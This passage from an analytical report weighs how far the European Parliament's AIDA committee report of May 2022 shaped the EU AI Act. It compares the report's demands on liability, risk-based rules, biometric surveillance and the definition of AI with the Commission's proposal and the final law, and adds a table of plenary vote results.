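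Some of the coverage also contained a small error. According to the English release, the EU should not *always* regulate AI as a technology. Pingen kept the "always", but Mangin and ActuIA both dropped it, which turns a qualified remark into a rule. The Mangin and ActuIA articles are translations from French, so the word may have been missing from the French release.

The most informative article on the disagreements was about the committee vote in March. Bertuzzi (2022), in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, first published by the news site Euractiv, reported that progressive groups had attacked Voss's draft for dwelling on international competition and Europe's inevitable decline. Left-wing and centrist members had also insisted on removing his calls to reform the GDPR. Boeselager was pleased with the strong language on access to data for researchers, start-ups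 and small companies. A search found no Euractiv article on the plenary vote.

### The promise to feed into the AI Act

Parliament said in its press release that the report would "feed into" its work on AI, in particular the AI Act. ActuIA, PYMNTS and Science|Business repeated this without questioning it. The Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees, which were handling the Act, planned to vote on it in late September 2022 but did not do so until May 2023.

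In March, several parliamentary officials had been more cautious, telling Bertuzzi that the connection between the report and the Act should not be exaggerated because negotiations on the Act would be much tougher. Colleagues had accused Voss of trying to link the two files. He still got his wording on risk-based rules, regulatory sandboxes and law enforcement into the AIDA report, but facial recognition stayed out.

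The European Parliamentary Research Service, Parliament's in-house research department, compiled a study of more than 3,000 pages on how the Commission followed up Parliament's non-legislative resolutions between 2019 and 2024. Its entry on the AIDA resolution takes up fourteen pages, with tables that set Parliament's text beside the Commission's formal replies and any action that followed. Readers can use the entry to check individual requests, such as those on research funding. Even a very favourable reply would be weak evidence that the resolution shaped the AI Act, because the Commission had proposed the Act a year before the vote.

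That order of events is the main difficulty in judging the report's influence. The AIDA report cites the Commission's proposal in its opening pages, as the EPP Group's reprint shows. If a demand in the report matches something in the proposal, Parliament was endorsing an existing plan. Only changes made to the proposal after 2021 could reflect the report's influence, and even those could have come from elsewhere.

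### A regulation instead of a directive

The AI Act is a regulation, as Parliament wanted all new digital laws to be, but the Commission had already proposed it as one.

Liability law is a better test, because the Commission had not yet proposed anything on it when Parliament voted. According to Pinsent Masons, members wanted compulsory insurance and strict liability for high-risk AI, meaning that the victim would not have to prove fault. For other AI systems, they wanted the operator to be presumed at fault unless it could show it had taken due care.

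The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022, less than five months after the vote. The directive would have made it easier for victims to prove their case, but it did not include strict liability for operators of high-risk systems. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025. Parliament had been asking for strict liability since 2020, so the demand in the AIDA report was not new (European Parliament, 2024).

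### Obligations that depend on risk

The risk-based approach is the most obvious similarity between the report and the Act. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and requires certain other systems only to be transparent, for instance by telling people they are talking to a machine. The 2021 proposal had the same structure. According to the same briefing, the Council had asked for a risk-based and proportionate approach in 2020.

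Parliament's own accounts make the order of events unclear. *How has Parliament responded to the rise of artificial intelligence?* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024) discusses the AIDA roadmap of May 2022 immediately before stating that the Commission's 2021 proposal was risk-based "as Parliament advocated". The roadmap came too late to influence that proposal, but Parliament's October 2020 resolution on AI ethics, which called for a comprehensive framework, could have influenced it.

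Some of the details were not new either. Pinsent Masons includes the demand for "stop buttons" on high-risk systems among the recommendations relevant to the Act, but the Commission's proposal already required that human overseers be able to interrupt such a system with a stop button or something similar. The proposal also provided for regulatory sandboxes.

One later change did bring the AI Act close to the AIDA report's own test for high-risk uses. Under the Commission's proposal, every system used for a listed purpose, such as sorting job applications, counted as high-risk. The final Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but listed systems that profile people always remain high-risk. Parliament's negotiators could have taken the idea for the exemption from the report. But it could easily have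 come about without the report, since the Council added a similar exemption to its own version in December 2022 and companies had been complaining that the list was too broad.

In September 2025, Commission official Yvo Volman told members of Parliament that there would be no overall moratorium on the AI Act, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Two months later, the Commission proposed postponing the obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for most listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement would give companies more time to comply but keep the principle of risk-based rules.

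### Surveillance and biometric identification

The Commission's proposal already banned the social scoring by public authorities that the AIDA report rejected. It also banned the police from using real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions for serious crime, terrorist threats and missing persons.

Parliament went much further in June 2023, when it voted for a ban without exceptions. That position is very unlikely to have come from the AIDA report, which did not call for a ban. It is much closer to what Benifei demanded in his press statement on the day of the AIDA vote. Parliament had also called for a ban on the automated recognition of people in public spaces in October 2021, in a resolution on AI in criminal law that the AIDA report lists among its sources. After the June 2023 vote, Parliament had to accept exceptions for the police again in negotiations with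 the Council.

The final Act also contains new bans on social scoring by private companies as well as public authorities, on the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, and on most uses of AI to read people's emotions at work or in schools. The ban on reading emotions overlaps with the report's objection to covert monitoring of workers, but it also covers open monitoring and applies only to emotions. A company can still use AI to monitor its workers' performance, subject to the rules for high-risk systems.

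### Changes that Parliament won later

The European Parliamentary Research Service credits Parliament with several other changes to the proposal, including an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, a right to complain, a right to an explanation of some decisions, and rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The AIDA report was written before ChatGPT came out, so it is probably not the source of the rules on general-purpose models.

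In the report, members suggested that developers assess the risks of their systems before selling them, in combination with data protection impact assessments. The Act contains a related duty, but it falls mainly on public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems, which have to consider the effects on people's rights before first using the systems. Members also wanted consumers to be able to insist on a human review of individual decisions, whereas the Act gives people an explanation.

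The strongest evidence that AIDA influenced the AI Act is the definition of an AI system, which the final Act takes largely from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Maydell, the EPP's coordinator on AIDA, was also responsible for the Industry Committee's opinion on the Act. Agence Europe's *Eva Maydell’s opinion report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022) reports that the committee approved it on 14 June by 61 votes to 2. The opinion aligned the definition with the OECD's and added an exemption for research, which is also in the final Act. Maydell and Voss later wrote that they had promoted both ideas through AIDA.

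This suggests that AIDA influenced the AI Act more through its members than through the vote on 3 May. Tudorache and Benifei had finished their draft on the Act before Parliament adopted the AIDA report, and the two responsible committees debated the draft on 11 May, according to Agence Europe. The rapporteurs had spent a year and a half on AIDA discussing the same questions, and would probably have written much the same draft if Parliament had rejected the report.

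Voss also took arguments from AIDA into the new negotiations. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports that he proposed a European council for AI that could include the national authorities. The article repeats Agence Europe's earlier mistake of tracing the idea to the report AIDA adopted in March. The Commission's 2021 proposal had already provided for a European AI board.

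### How the votes on the AI Act compare

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023 and the final law on 13 March 2024. The table compares these votes with the vote on the AIDA report and the 2020 vote on AI ethics. The result of the 2020 vote comes from Parltrack.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics, October 2020 | 559 | 44 | 88 | 81% |
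| AIDA report, May 2022 | 495 | 34 | 102 | 78% |
| Position on the AI Act, June 2023 | 499 | 28 | 93 | 80% |
| Final AI Act, March 2024 | 523 | 46 | 49 | 85% |

A large majority supported regulating AI before AIDA had done much work, and that majority was about the same size afterwards, so the totals do not suggest that the committee won over many sceptics. The final vote had the fewest abstentions, perhaps because members now had to decide whether to have a law at all.

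### Later claims about AIDA

The strongest claims for AIDA's influence come from people with a stake in it. In a brochure published by the EPP Group (2024) on 13 May 2024, less than a month before the European elections, Maydell and Voss write that the group's approach "greatly influenced the EU AI Act" and that the AIDA roadmap strongly shaped Parliament's positions on AI. They do not name an article of the Act that would have been different without the report. In the foreword, Weber credits AIDA's members with ensuring guardrails for systems such as ChatGPT, although ChatGPT did not exist when the committee finished its work.

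In *European Parliament's AI-related activities*, Parliament's science and technology panel (STOA) is vaguer, citing AIDA as an example of how Parliament was at the forefront of AI regulation.

Voss was not satisfied with the AI Act. Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024) reports that, a week before the final vote, he drew up a ten-point plan for how the Commission could deal with the Act's weak points. He wanted to make it easier for members of his group to vote for the Act.
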